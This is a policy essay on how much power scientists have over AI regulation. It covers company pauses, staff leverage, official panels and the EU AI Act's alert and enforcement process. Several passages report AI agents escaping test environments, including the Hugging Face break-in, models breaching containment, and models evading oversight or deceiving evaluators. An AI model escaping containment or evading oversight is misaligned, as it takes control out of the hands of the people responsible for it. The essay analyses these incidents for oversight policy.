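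- If h < 4, A should race whatever B does.
- If 4 < h < 6, A should do whatever B does, so each will restrain itself if it trusts the other to.
- If h > 6, A should restrain itself even if B races.

Warnings can therefore change a company's behaviour only if they push its estimate past one of these thresholds. Embedded evaluators would help most in the middle range, because each company wants to stop and only needs to know that the other has stopped. Below 4, each company would cheat if it could, so an agreement would also need penalties.

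Several facts fit the table. Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause alone, citing competitors. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting in September, Altman discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay on the same day as Amodei's sequel, arguing that shared standards would keep careful laboratories from falling behind. They want companies to prove that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI has promised to publish its own progress on this measure. Rivals could then see roughly how fast OpenAI was moving, though they would still have to trust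 the published numbers.

The pauses are harder to explain, because by this reasoning a company that races whatever its rival does should never have paused alone. One explanation is that, in practice, restraint comes in degrees. Suppose an 11-day pause loses a company 0.2 points of market position, but repairing its test environment prevents 0.5 points of expected losses from lawsuits, departing customers and government intervention. The company should then pause even if no other company ever does. That would explain why most of the year's pauses were short, followed an accident, and ended once the company had made its repairs. A company makes repairs like these to protect itself, so its leaders can order them without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

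A six-week delay with no incident is harder to explain this way. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which also counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November. If Anthropic's lead over a rival is three months, six weeks uses up nearly half of it. Perhaps Amodei's own h is above 6, at least for a delay of this length. Or perhaps the delay hurt Anthropic less than it seems, since the company had just raised a lot of money, smaller research was continuing, and its shares rose 5% on the day of the announcement. January should provide better evidence. If Anthropic extends the delay while rivals release stronger models, publicity could hardly justify the ground it loses.

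The real situation is also harder than a two-player game, because an agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic would leave out Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers, each of which could gain from the others' restraint. American antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce, may prevent even OpenAI and Anthropic from making a deal. Amodei can order a delay at Anthropic, but, much like Hinton, he depends on other people's decisions for most of what he says he wants.

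### What staff scientists can do

The scientists who work for these executives can refuse a task, resign, publish what they know or sign a statement. Refusal has worked at least once. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025. Google had many other customers and lost little by giving up the contract. Refusing to help train a flagship model would hurt the company far more, so management would have more reason to give the work to other people.

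Resignations draw attention to a problem, as Jacob Coxon's did in Congress, but they also remove a cautious person from the company. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling future systems, left in May 2024 and complained publicly that safety had come second to "shiny products". OpenAI broke up his team. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 and founded Anthropic, which gave them authority over a laboratory but also created another competitor for OpenAI.

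Publishing has had more definite results. In 2024, reporters revealed that departing OpenAI staff could lose their shares under their exit agreements if they criticised the company. OpenAI then released former employees from those terms. California's whistleblower protections now cover staff who report certain dangers. But researchers can only report dangers they know about, and companies can limit what each researcher knows, as Groves did on the Manhattan Project.

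Signing a statement is the easiest of the four options and usually the weakest. The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July 2026 asked for government help but made no threats. In 2023, most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, and he returned within days. No comparable majority has made such a threat over safety. This may be because staff own shares and because those who object most strongly have often already left.

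Job applicants have some leverage too. Amodei says he has asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. After a few did, he says, the other companies almost always took an interest in the same practice. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates name a practice mainly to show that they fit in. The method would still work if the rival company believed them, but it can only spread practices that a company is willing to adopt to hire people.

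All this leverage depends on companies needing their scientists. As AI does a growing share of the research, a company could lose many of its researchers and still keep training models, so staff who want to gain influence by threatening to leave have more reason to do it soon.

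## Scientists with official roles: panels, institutes and the European Union

Some scientists who warn about AI risk hold posts that governments created, so they can reach officials without help from a newspaper or an employer. These posts vary widely in authority. The table starts with bodies that can only report and ends with one that can fine companies.

| Body | Founding text | Who chooses the scientists | What the body may demand | If others ignore it |
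|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Mandate from the Bletchley summit, 2023 | Britain chose the chair; governments nominate advisers | Nothing | No consequence |
| UN scientific panel on AI | General Assembly resolution, 2025 | The General Assembly, from the secretary-general's list | Nothing | No consequence |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government decision, 2023 | The science ministry | Nothing; companies grant access | The developer can still release the model |
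| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce Department decision, 2023 | The Commerce Department | Nothing; companies grant access | The developer can still release the model |
| EU scientific panel | AI Act, Article 68 | European Commission | It can ask the Commission to demand information | The Commission need not act |
| Drafters of the EU Code of Practice | AI Act, Article 56 | The Commission's AI Office | Nothing | Companies can comply with the Act in another way |
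| The Commission's AI Office | AI Act | European Commission | Documents, access to models, corrective steps | Fines or withdrawal of the model |

### Reports without recommendations

At a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, governments asked for a shared account of the evidence on AI risk. Britain commissioned it, Bengio chairs it, and its secretariat works inside the UK AI Security Institute, according to the policy institute IISD. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026), which came out in February 2026. Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated one member of an advisory panel, but the experts had full discretion over the content. Scientists on the UN climate panel have less independence, since governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line.

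Bengio notes, however, that the advisers gave only technical feedback, and that neither they nor the report endorse any particular regulation. Even so, according to IISD, the report recommends combining several safeguards, including tests for dangerous capabilities and incident reports, both of which Bengio and Hinton in 2023 had asked governments to require. The report presents these safeguards as good practice but doesn't call for laws requiring them, so a minister can accept every finding and still let companies decide whether to adopt the safeguards.

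The International AI Safety Report has mainly influenced how the issue is framed, which is step 2 of the five-step scale. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for proof may act too late, while those that act early may adopt rules that turn out to be useless or harmful. Readers who accept this description accept that waiting is risky, which is a large part of the case for precautionary policy.

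The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a more formal mandate but no more authority. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. Every year they must write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report and present it at a meeting of governments and other interested groups. They review existing research but cannot require a company or a government to hand over anything.

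States narrowed the panel's scope during negotiations. In one draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the preamble used the words "non-military domain" only to describe an earlier UN agreement. By the 17 July draft, the preamble limited the panel's own work to that domain. The final resolution kept this wording, so the panel cannot assess AI in weapons.

The United States objected even to this. The panel's members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Inquirer, and an American representative complained that the selection had not been transparent. She added that her country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. But the panel had no authority, so she may have been objecting to what such a body could become, or to a rival source of official opinion about what is dangerous.

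### Testing by consent

The British and American institutes can learn things that neither panel can, because companies let them test models before release. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, without passing a law to establish it. The institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the government said in its founding paper that the institute was not a regulator. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute. They concentrated its work on serious dangers such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. Research on keeping AI under control continued, so risk-focused scientists lost less from the change than researchers who study discrimination did.

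The American institute changed more. The Biden administration set it up in the Commerce Department in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and it signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main government contact for voluntary testing. He told it to focus on "demonstrable" risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. That focus fits badly with precautionary policy, which acts before a risk has been demonstrated. He also told it to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation.

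Neither institute can stop the release of a model. When American officials held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI in June 2026, they used a directive and a request from the administration, not a power of the center. Neither institute has its own statute, so a minister could change its mission by announcement.

Their findings can still change what companies do. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that the American center had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for the user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The scientific finding clearly led to a decision, but the repair took little effort and OpenAI wanted a secure product anyway. A finding that a model should not be released at all would be a much harder test of the scientists' influence.

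In April 2026 the British institute published tests of the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Mythos within six days, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter, and the government then wrote to business leaders. The letter could prompt companies to improve their defences but did not bind Anthropic. Farrell, an analyst cited in the newsletter, points out that the British approach relies on developers' goodwill and recommends combining British technical skill with the EU's legal powers.

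### How the EU's scientists can raise an alarm

The EU's AI Act gives independent scientists a formal role in enforcement. On 1 June 2026, the Commission appointed 60 scientists to its scientific panel for renewable two-year terms. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), they must have no conflicts of interest with AI developers, take no instructions from anyone, and keep companies' information confidential.

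Scientists who focus on AI risk are well represented on the panel. The European Commission lists Bengio among the members, along with Marius Hobbhahn, whose organisation Apollo Research tests models for deception, and Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at METR. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, was the first executive director of the Cambridge centre where Shahar Avin conceived Intelligence Rising. The panel also includes experts in law, ethics and other parts of computer science, so its members are not a single bloc.

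The panel's main instrument is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models for the Commission. The path from suspicion to action has several steps:

1. Panel members have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model meets them if training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53.
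2. They write an alert that gives the facts, the reasons and a contact at the company.
3. A simple majority of the panel approves it, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled.
4. The panel sends the alert to the AI Office through a secure interface.
5. The AI Office informs the AI Board, which represents the member states.
6. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model, ask the company to reduce the risk, or order it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may also classify the model as posing systemic risk, which brings additional duties.
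7. A company that does not comply may have to pay a fine.

The scientists control the process only as far as step 4. Under the EU AI Act's *Article 90* (2024), the Commission "may exercise" its powers after an alert, so it can choose not to, and the article sets no deadline. Ignoring a public warning from 31 appointed experts would embarrass the Commission, particularly if an accident followed, but this pressure counts as influence rather than power under Bachrach and Baratz's test.

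The panel can also use a weaker power: if a third of its members (20 of 60) agree, it can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, though the AI Office may refuse. A worried minority can therefore propose questions, but it must persuade colleagues before the panel can issue a warning. This requirement protects companies from a few alarmed experts, but it could also delay a correct warning when the evidence is still ambiguous.

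### The code that companies sign

Independent experts had more say over the rules themselves. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents, and protect their models from theft, but it leaves the details to a Code of Practice. The AI Office appointed independent chairs, who drafted the code after consulting companies, campaigners and academics, and the office published it in July 2025. Bengio chaired the working group on technical ways to reduce risk, and Matthias Samwald, now also a member of the scientific panel, chaired the one on risk assessment.

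In its chapter on safety and security, companies promise to define in advance how much risk they will accept, and not to proceed with a model that exceeds that limit. They also promise to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. The first promise resembles the release bans that the governors of California and New York rejected, though it is weaker because each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. But the AI Office can question those criteria, whereas an auditor in Illinois has to take a company's standards as given.

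Signing is voluntary. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act and prove in another way that they do. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*.

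The scientists had no vote on the Act, and the Commission and member states could have rejected their code. But they helped turn a general duty to reduce systemic risk into specific instructions for several of the largest developers. This is probably the closest they have come to step 4 anywhere, because the duty is binding law and they wrote an officially accepted description of how to meet it.

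### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists "loss of control" among the dangers that developers of the most advanced models must address. A central fear of scientists who warn about AI risk is therefore now an official category. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a large developer, that could be about 11 days' revenue, compared with less than one day's for a first violation in Illinois.

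So far the Commission has used its power to ask questions:

- In late August it sent its first information requests. Some of the most advanced developers had to explain their security, their use of outside evaluators, and how they monitor models on the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. More than 30 companies had to account for their training data.
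- On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which agents had escaped from tests. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* reports that it received answers on 24 November.
- In early December it was planning formal proceedings against both companies, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, but might wait until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

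It had not fined a developer or ordered one to withdraw a model. Four months is a short time for a regulator, and the AI Office has said its first choice is informal dialogue with companies. But the incident that prompted the questions took place in July. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission did not have complete information. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as admitting that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press.

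Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers models still in testing, Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts some research before a product reaches the market, because a company that fears penalties for every bad test result may test less. But the Act also obliges developers to reduce risks that arise during development, and an agent that breaks into another company's servers is no longer merely part of an experiment. A Commission official offered a compromise in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as he said had happened with Hugging Face.

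This compromise would let the Commission punish escapes but would be less useful for preventing them, because under the official's reading the rules don't apply to the test environment until it fails. Virkkunen takes the broader view that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. If a court eventually adopts the narrowest reading, the Act will be weakest against the danger that worries Bengio most, which is that a developer loses control of a model before anyone has bought it.

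The Commission may also lack the staff and political freedom to act. In a study cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the think tank Pour Demain judged the AI Office's planned staff too small and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Irish Times (2026) reported in March that the Commission had hired outside specialists, including METR, to help spot models evading human oversight. President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms, so a fine for OpenAI could lead to a trade dispute.

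In an open letter to European leaders, Russell and others call for the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They also want the Commission to be able to check companies' claims about computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the newsletter, shares these aims.

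### From a panel to a legal demand

On 9 October 2026, 80 days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Virkkunen met the scientific panel to discuss loss of control. The agenda included recursive self-improvement and "monitorability" (how well people can follow what a model is doing). The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The companies had to list every case in which a model had breached containment, state whether the breach had affected the EU, and explain what they had changed.

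The panel, an official body of scientists, thus influenced a legally binding demand by contributing questions after the Commission had decided to consult it. It did not contribute a finding or start the process with a qualified alert, and no alert had become public by early December.

Any competent official would have asked how many incidents there were and whether they had affected Europe, so by Dahl's comparison the scientists probably added little to those questions, and M is close to zero. Uuk reports that the Commission also asked about signs that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, which is a more specialised question. It could have come from the panel, which had discussed the subject four weeks earlier, or from the AI Office's own staff, and only dated drafts of the requests could settle which.

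The lack of an alert is weak evidence that the procedure has failed. The Hugging Face case was already widely known, and the Commission could question OpenAI without an alert. The procedure matters most when scientists on the panel notice a danger before officials do. To do so, they need information, which comes mainly from published research, their own work, or companies that answer only if the AI Office agrees to ask.

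### Who wanted the mandates to be narrow?

Governments may want scientific advice that they are free to ignore. Scientists may also accept narrow mandates because these keep them involved in policy discussions and make their reports easier to trust.

The legal texts mostly support the first explanation. States wrote the UN panel's terms and tightened them during negotiations, months before the General Assembly appointed any members. European lawmakers adopted the word "may" in Article 90 two years before the Commission chose its experts. Ministers in London and Washington changed their institutes' missions without asking the researchers' permission. These decisions did not depend on scientists being timid.

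However, governments sometimes let advisers recommend policies. The European Group on Ethics, which also advises the Commission, provides both advice and policy recommendations, according to the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*. These do not bind the Commission either. Governments seem to protect their freedom to refuse advice most consistently, and they can tolerate policy recommendations as long as they keep that freedom.

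The second explanation fits Bengio's conduct. He has argued for licensing and signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, yet he chairs a report that endorses no policy. He apparently accepts that limit as chair and campaigns in other roles. He has good reason to, since some of the governments that nominated advisers would probably have declined to take part in a report that recommended licences, and readers who distrust campaigners might have dismissed its evidence. The EU panel's members similarly accept confidentiality in return for a chance to see what companies have told the regulator. But motives are hard to infer from conduct, and scientists on these bodies may have accepted the limits because no other terms were offered.

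Governments' reluctance is therefore the better explanation for the weak mandates, though the scientists' wish for access and trust better explains why eminent people serve under them. The General Assembly's review of the UN panel's terms, in the session that begins in September 2027, can test this. If the panel's members ask for the right to request incident data from companies, but states refuse to grant it, then governments are limiting the panel. The scientists are at least partly responsible for the limit if they never ask.

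## Whether scientists should have more power over AI policy

Governments may be right to keep scientists' mandates weak. Nobody elected Bengio, and a democracy may be working as it should when experts advise and elected officials decide. The gap between scientists' influence on ideas and their power over policy is a failure only if they should have more authority.

### The case for handing over some authority

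The argument for giving them more runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced AI could do harm that nobody can reverse.
2. Scientists who study it will see that harm coming before other people do.
3. Elected politicians usually act only after harm has happened.
4. So some authority to act early should pass to scientists.

The first premise is true of extinction, and perhaps of an AI agent that spreads faster than anyone can remove it, but not of most AI failures so far, including the Hugging Face break-in. It therefore supports special authority over a few very capable models, but not over AI in schools or hiring. Caution can also do irreversible harm. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model would save 200 hospital patients a month. If it were delayed by three months, 600 patients would die who could have been saved. The delay would still save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance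 of a disaster that kills a million people by 0.1 percentage points, which saves 1,000 lives on average, but not if it cut the chance by only 0.01 points, which saves 100.

Scientists have a mixed record of predicting the risks of new technologies. Bush and Conant were right about how long the American atomic monopoly would last, but the biologists at Asilomar feared experiments that turned out to be fairly safe. AI researchers disagree widely about the chance of catastrophe. The people best placed to notice a dangerous model often work for AI companies, and outside professors can't question them. This is a better argument for letting independent scientists see test results than for letting those scientists decide how to respond.

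Congress in 2026 fits the third premise well, but officials can act early if they believe a warning. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what caused the Antarctic ozone losses, and the Trump administration held back AI models in June before anyone had used them in a major attack.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would still need a fourth premise, that the people who know most about a danger should decide how much of it everyone else must accept. The democratic objection is mainly to this fourth premise.

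### Who decides how much risk is too much

Roger Pielke, an American political scientist, uses two examples to explain when knowledge can settle a decision. If a tornado is approaching, everyone wants to survive, so a good forecast is more or less enough to decide what to do. Abortion is different because people who agree on all the biology can still disagree about what the law should be. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), he argues that science plays a different role when people share values and face little uncertainty than when they don't. As the economist David Pannell puts it in *Tornado politics and abortion politics* (2007), science can reduce uncertainty but cannot resolve a conflict of values.

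Almost everyone wants to avoid extinction, but people disagree about how likely AI is to cause it and what they would give up to reduce the risk. A cancer patient who hopes AI will help find a cure and a healthy professor could accept the same forecast and want different laws. Risk-focused scientists, however, tend to treat AI like an approaching tornado, where people agree on the goal and need only a forecast to decide what to do.

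Pielke, in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, describes four roles that a scientist can take:

- A pure scientist does research and stays out of policy.
- A science arbiter answers factual questions that decision-makers ask.
- An issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to one policy.
- An honest broker clarifies or widens the range of options and leaves the choice to others.

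Pielke considers advocacy a healthy part of democracy. He objects to "stealth" advocates, who present a political preference as if it were a scientific result. Bengio advocates openly when he campaigns, and acts as something like an arbiter when he chairs the International AI Safety Report. Pielke thinks one person can rarely be an arbiter or an honest broker on a contested subject, so he recommends committees for both roles.

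Critics doubt that anyone can lay out options neutrally. 4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* prefers the political scientist Charles Lindblom's idea of a "thoughtful partisan". Such a person admits to serving certain interests and values but tries to help solve a shared problem instead of closing off choices.

The philosopher Heather Douglas argues in *Inductive risk and values in science* (2000) that scientists need values inside their research wherever a mistake would have consequences outside it. This makes it hard to have scientists supply only facts and leave values to politicians. Her examples come from studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, in which a pathologist has to decide whether a borderline growth in a rat's liver is a tumour. Counting doubtful cases as tumours may lead regulators to restrict a harmless amount of the chemical, while not counting them may lead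 regulators to permit a harmful amount. Someone testing an AI model faces the same kind of choice when it is unclear whether the model was trying to deceive its overseers.

A little arithmetic shows how much depends on this. Let p be the chance that a model would cause a disaster if released, H the harm of that disaster, and C the cost of holding back a model that is in fact safe. Holding it back is better on average if pH > (1 − p)C, which means

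p > C / (C + H)

The threshold is 1% if H is 99 times C, and 10% if H is 9 times C. Two scientists who both put p at 5% could therefore agree on every fact and still report opposite verdicts, "unsafe" and "safe enough".

In *Values in Science*, Douglas discusses a distinction between direct and indirect roles for values. Roughly, a scientist's fear of disaster may lead her to ask for stronger evidence of safety, but it can't itself count as evidence of danger. Douglas does not conclude that scientists may believe whatever suits their politics. Legislators could take over part of the judgement by choosing the threshold in advance. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk sets only part of that threshold. It specifies an amount of harm but requires a "material" risk, so whoever applies it must decide how probable the harm has to be.

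The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch objects to this style of reasoning, arguing that numbers about distant catastrophes give a false impression of precision and draw attention away from present harms that are harder to quantify. The criticism is fair against anyone who would ban a model because of a personal estimate of the probability of catastrophe, but it applies much less to a count of how often a model broke out of a test environment.

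Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, makes a more political objection. He compares AI safety campaigners to a Marxist vanguard, a small enlightened group that claims special knowledge of humanity's future and restricts other people for their own good, according to ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026). But restricting a company that releases a dangerous model is not paternalism, because it protects other people who never agreed to the risk. Sankar's worry about special knowledge is still reasonable if the group's forecasts can't be checked and nobody can dismiss the group.

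Whether people would accept a panel with real authority depends partly on the country. Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of science and society, uses the term "civic epistemology" for the ways a society tests claims to knowledge before relying on them in public decisions. Her book *Designs on Nature* (2005) compared the politics of biotechnology in the United States, Britain and Germany. Broadly, Americans expect rival experts to attack one another in public, the British trust individuals with a record of public service, and Germans trust committees that represent the main interests. A panel that looks balanced to Germans may therefore look to Americans like one side's expert witnesses, and opponents will ask who is paying its members.

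### The complaint that they already have too much

Since at least 2023, American critics have been asking whether scientists should have more power over AI policy. The best-documented version of their complaint is Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023). It concerns Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for what became the first group of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays people with technical training to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three Horizon fellows worked for three senators who were leading on AI legislation, although one fellow dealt mainly with biosecurity. Another, who had come straight from OpenAI, worked for Senator Blumenthal, who was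 planning a licensing system.

RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023. That April, RAND researcher Jeff Alstott circulated a detailed licensing proposal that he claimed to have shared with about 40 congressional staff. He asked recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he made the request because the proposal wasn't final, and that funders do not influence its findings.

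Critics also point to ties with AI companies. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and one of the grantmaker's officers sat on Anthropic's board. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that licences would entrench the few companies able to comply with them. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowships a conflict of interest.

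Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursues no particular policy and does not screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risk. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophes, though it also said it valued ideological diversity. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to philanthropy. Horizon has since found other donors. According to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, tax filings for 2022 to 2024 record $30.1 million from 11 funders. The largest share, $11.8 million, came from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation.

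Open Philanthropy answered that licences would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and spare start-ups that build less dangerous systems. That is true until a start-up grows large enough to need a licence, when it would face costs that established rivals can more easily afford. But if large companies mainly wanted rules that keep competitors out, it is odd that OpenAI opposed SB 1047. Its president and his wife also gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a group that opposes curbs on AI and was trying to influence at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). Mowshowitz adds in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that companies discourage current staff from talking about extinction, which they would hardly do if the warnings were marketing. The charge of self-interest fits Anthropic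 better, since it has funded campaigners for regulation and drafted its own bill.

In November 2025, Trump's adviser David Sacks made the much larger claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" was to blame for public distrust of AI, as Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*. Sacks relied on the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who estimates that a few donors have spent over $1 billion on studying or reducing existential risk from AI. He thought this explained why 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, believe AI's benefits outweigh its harms. The two countries differ in many other ways, and the billion dollars covers research as well as publicity. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied that most people worry about cheating, bias and jobs, not the dangers the donors talk about. If he is right, the donors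 have influenced public opinion less than either Sacks or their admirers think.

By September 2026 the complaint had become part of the president's campaign against AI regulation. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes a memo by an outside political adviser, circulating in the White House, that accuses effective altruism of having "built the AI-doom pipeline". The movement's defenders told AFP that it has no leader and has for years given much more money to global health than to AI (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, AFP, 2026).

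The Stanford Review, a conservative student paper, went further and alleged a premeditated campaign. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* points out that the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Jacob Coxon 18 minutes before he announced his resignation, using an account less than a week old. This shows that Coxon planned his announcement with a newspaper, but not that he was insincere or that anyone directed the members of Congress who shared his post. Most of the article's other evidence is about people's former employers, donations, friendships and marriages.

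Some of those ties do matter. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, had received $36 million the previous November from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy (Smith, in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, used to work at Coefficient Giving. These ties are a reason to want investigators with other sources of money as well, though not a reason to think the findings were wrong, since OpenAI invited the investigators in and had itself admitted the break-in. Leicht, who wants more spending on AI safety, still thinks in *The Flood* that advocacy in Washington depends on a handful of organisations with a narrow range of tactical ideas, and that concentrated money invites a backlash.

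Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, defends paying for expertise before governments are ready to regulate. He also told Smith that philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical argument but would not win a majority vote. That is a good defence of research grants but a weaker defence of paying for help with laws, because a law binds the people who would have voted against it.

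The complaint is strongest as a demand for disclosure and more varied funding. It is hard to defend as a claim about power, because after years of fellowships and grants, no federal statute required anyone to test a frontier model. Congress could also hire more of its own experts. Zwetsloot says he hopes fellowships like Horizon's will one day be unnecessary.

### One failed test under three designs

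The same concerns would be more serious if scientists could block a model, because companies, ministers and donors would have more reason to care who sat on the panel. A government could appoint people who approve everything. A panel could also use its safety power for other aims, such as protecting jobs.

A hypothetical case shows how much the design matters. A company wants to release a model on 1 March. In February the model escapes its test environment in 4 of 200 runs. The company changes the model and reports no escapes in 50 more runs. If the escape rate were still 2%, the chance of 50 clean runs would be 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, so the new runs are weak evidence that the change worked. The company would need about 150 clean runs to reduce the chance of such a result at a 2% escape rate to 5%. A panel of nine scientists agrees on all of this but votes six to three against release. The three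 dissenters think that an escape would probably do little damage and that hospitals need the model now.

If scientists only advise, the panel sends its report to the company and the government, and either may ignore it. If the report is secret and the model later does harm, the public may never learn that anyone gave a warning. Even if the report is public, a minister can justify ignoring it by saying that the scientists were divided.

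**Scientists can force a public decision.** The panel's vote stops the release, and a named official then has 30 days to permit or forbid it in writing, giving reasons and attaching the panel's report. The official decides how much risk to accept. If the official doesn't decide in time, the model stays on hold and the company can ask a court to order a decision.

**Scientists can block a release.** The company can't release the model until a majority of the panel is satisfied. The official has no decision to make and can tell both sides that she can't change the outcome.

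| | Advise | Force a public decision | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers if the model is released and does harm | The company, and an official if the advice was public | The official who permitted it | The panel, if it approved the release |
| Who answers if a safe model is held back | Whoever took the advice | The panel at first, then the official | The panel, which voters can't remove |
| Likely failure | Nobody acts on a correct warning | The official approves everything | Too much caution, or capture |

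A panel that can block AI models also has a reason to be too cautious. If it approves a model that causes a disaster, people will blame the panel, but patients who would have benefited from a blocked model may never know it existed. Legislators could reduce this problem by letting the president override the panel. That would be close to requiring a public decision, except that nobody would have to explain leaving a block in place.

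Supporters of a veto can fairly point to medicines, which companies may not sell in most countries until a regulator approves them. In a University of Colorado podcast transcript (2023), Pielke cites vaccine approval as a case where expert committees generally work well. But in the United States, the outside scientists on those committees advise officials at the Food and Drug Administration, who decide under a standard that Congress wrote. Both also rely on clinical trials, whose methods companies and regulators accept. AI has no comparable test yet, so a panel of scientists with a veto over AI models would have to rely more on its own judgement, and better tests would strengthen the case for giving it one.

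For now, forcing a public decision seems the best of the three. It uses what scientists know, leaves the choice of acceptable risk to someone voters or their representatives can remove, and limits the damage a captured or overcautious panel can do. The EU panel's alert already does part of this, but it would also need a deadline and a duty for the Commission to give reasons. The main exception is an emergency in which hours matter, when scientists might need to impose a hold of a few days themselves.

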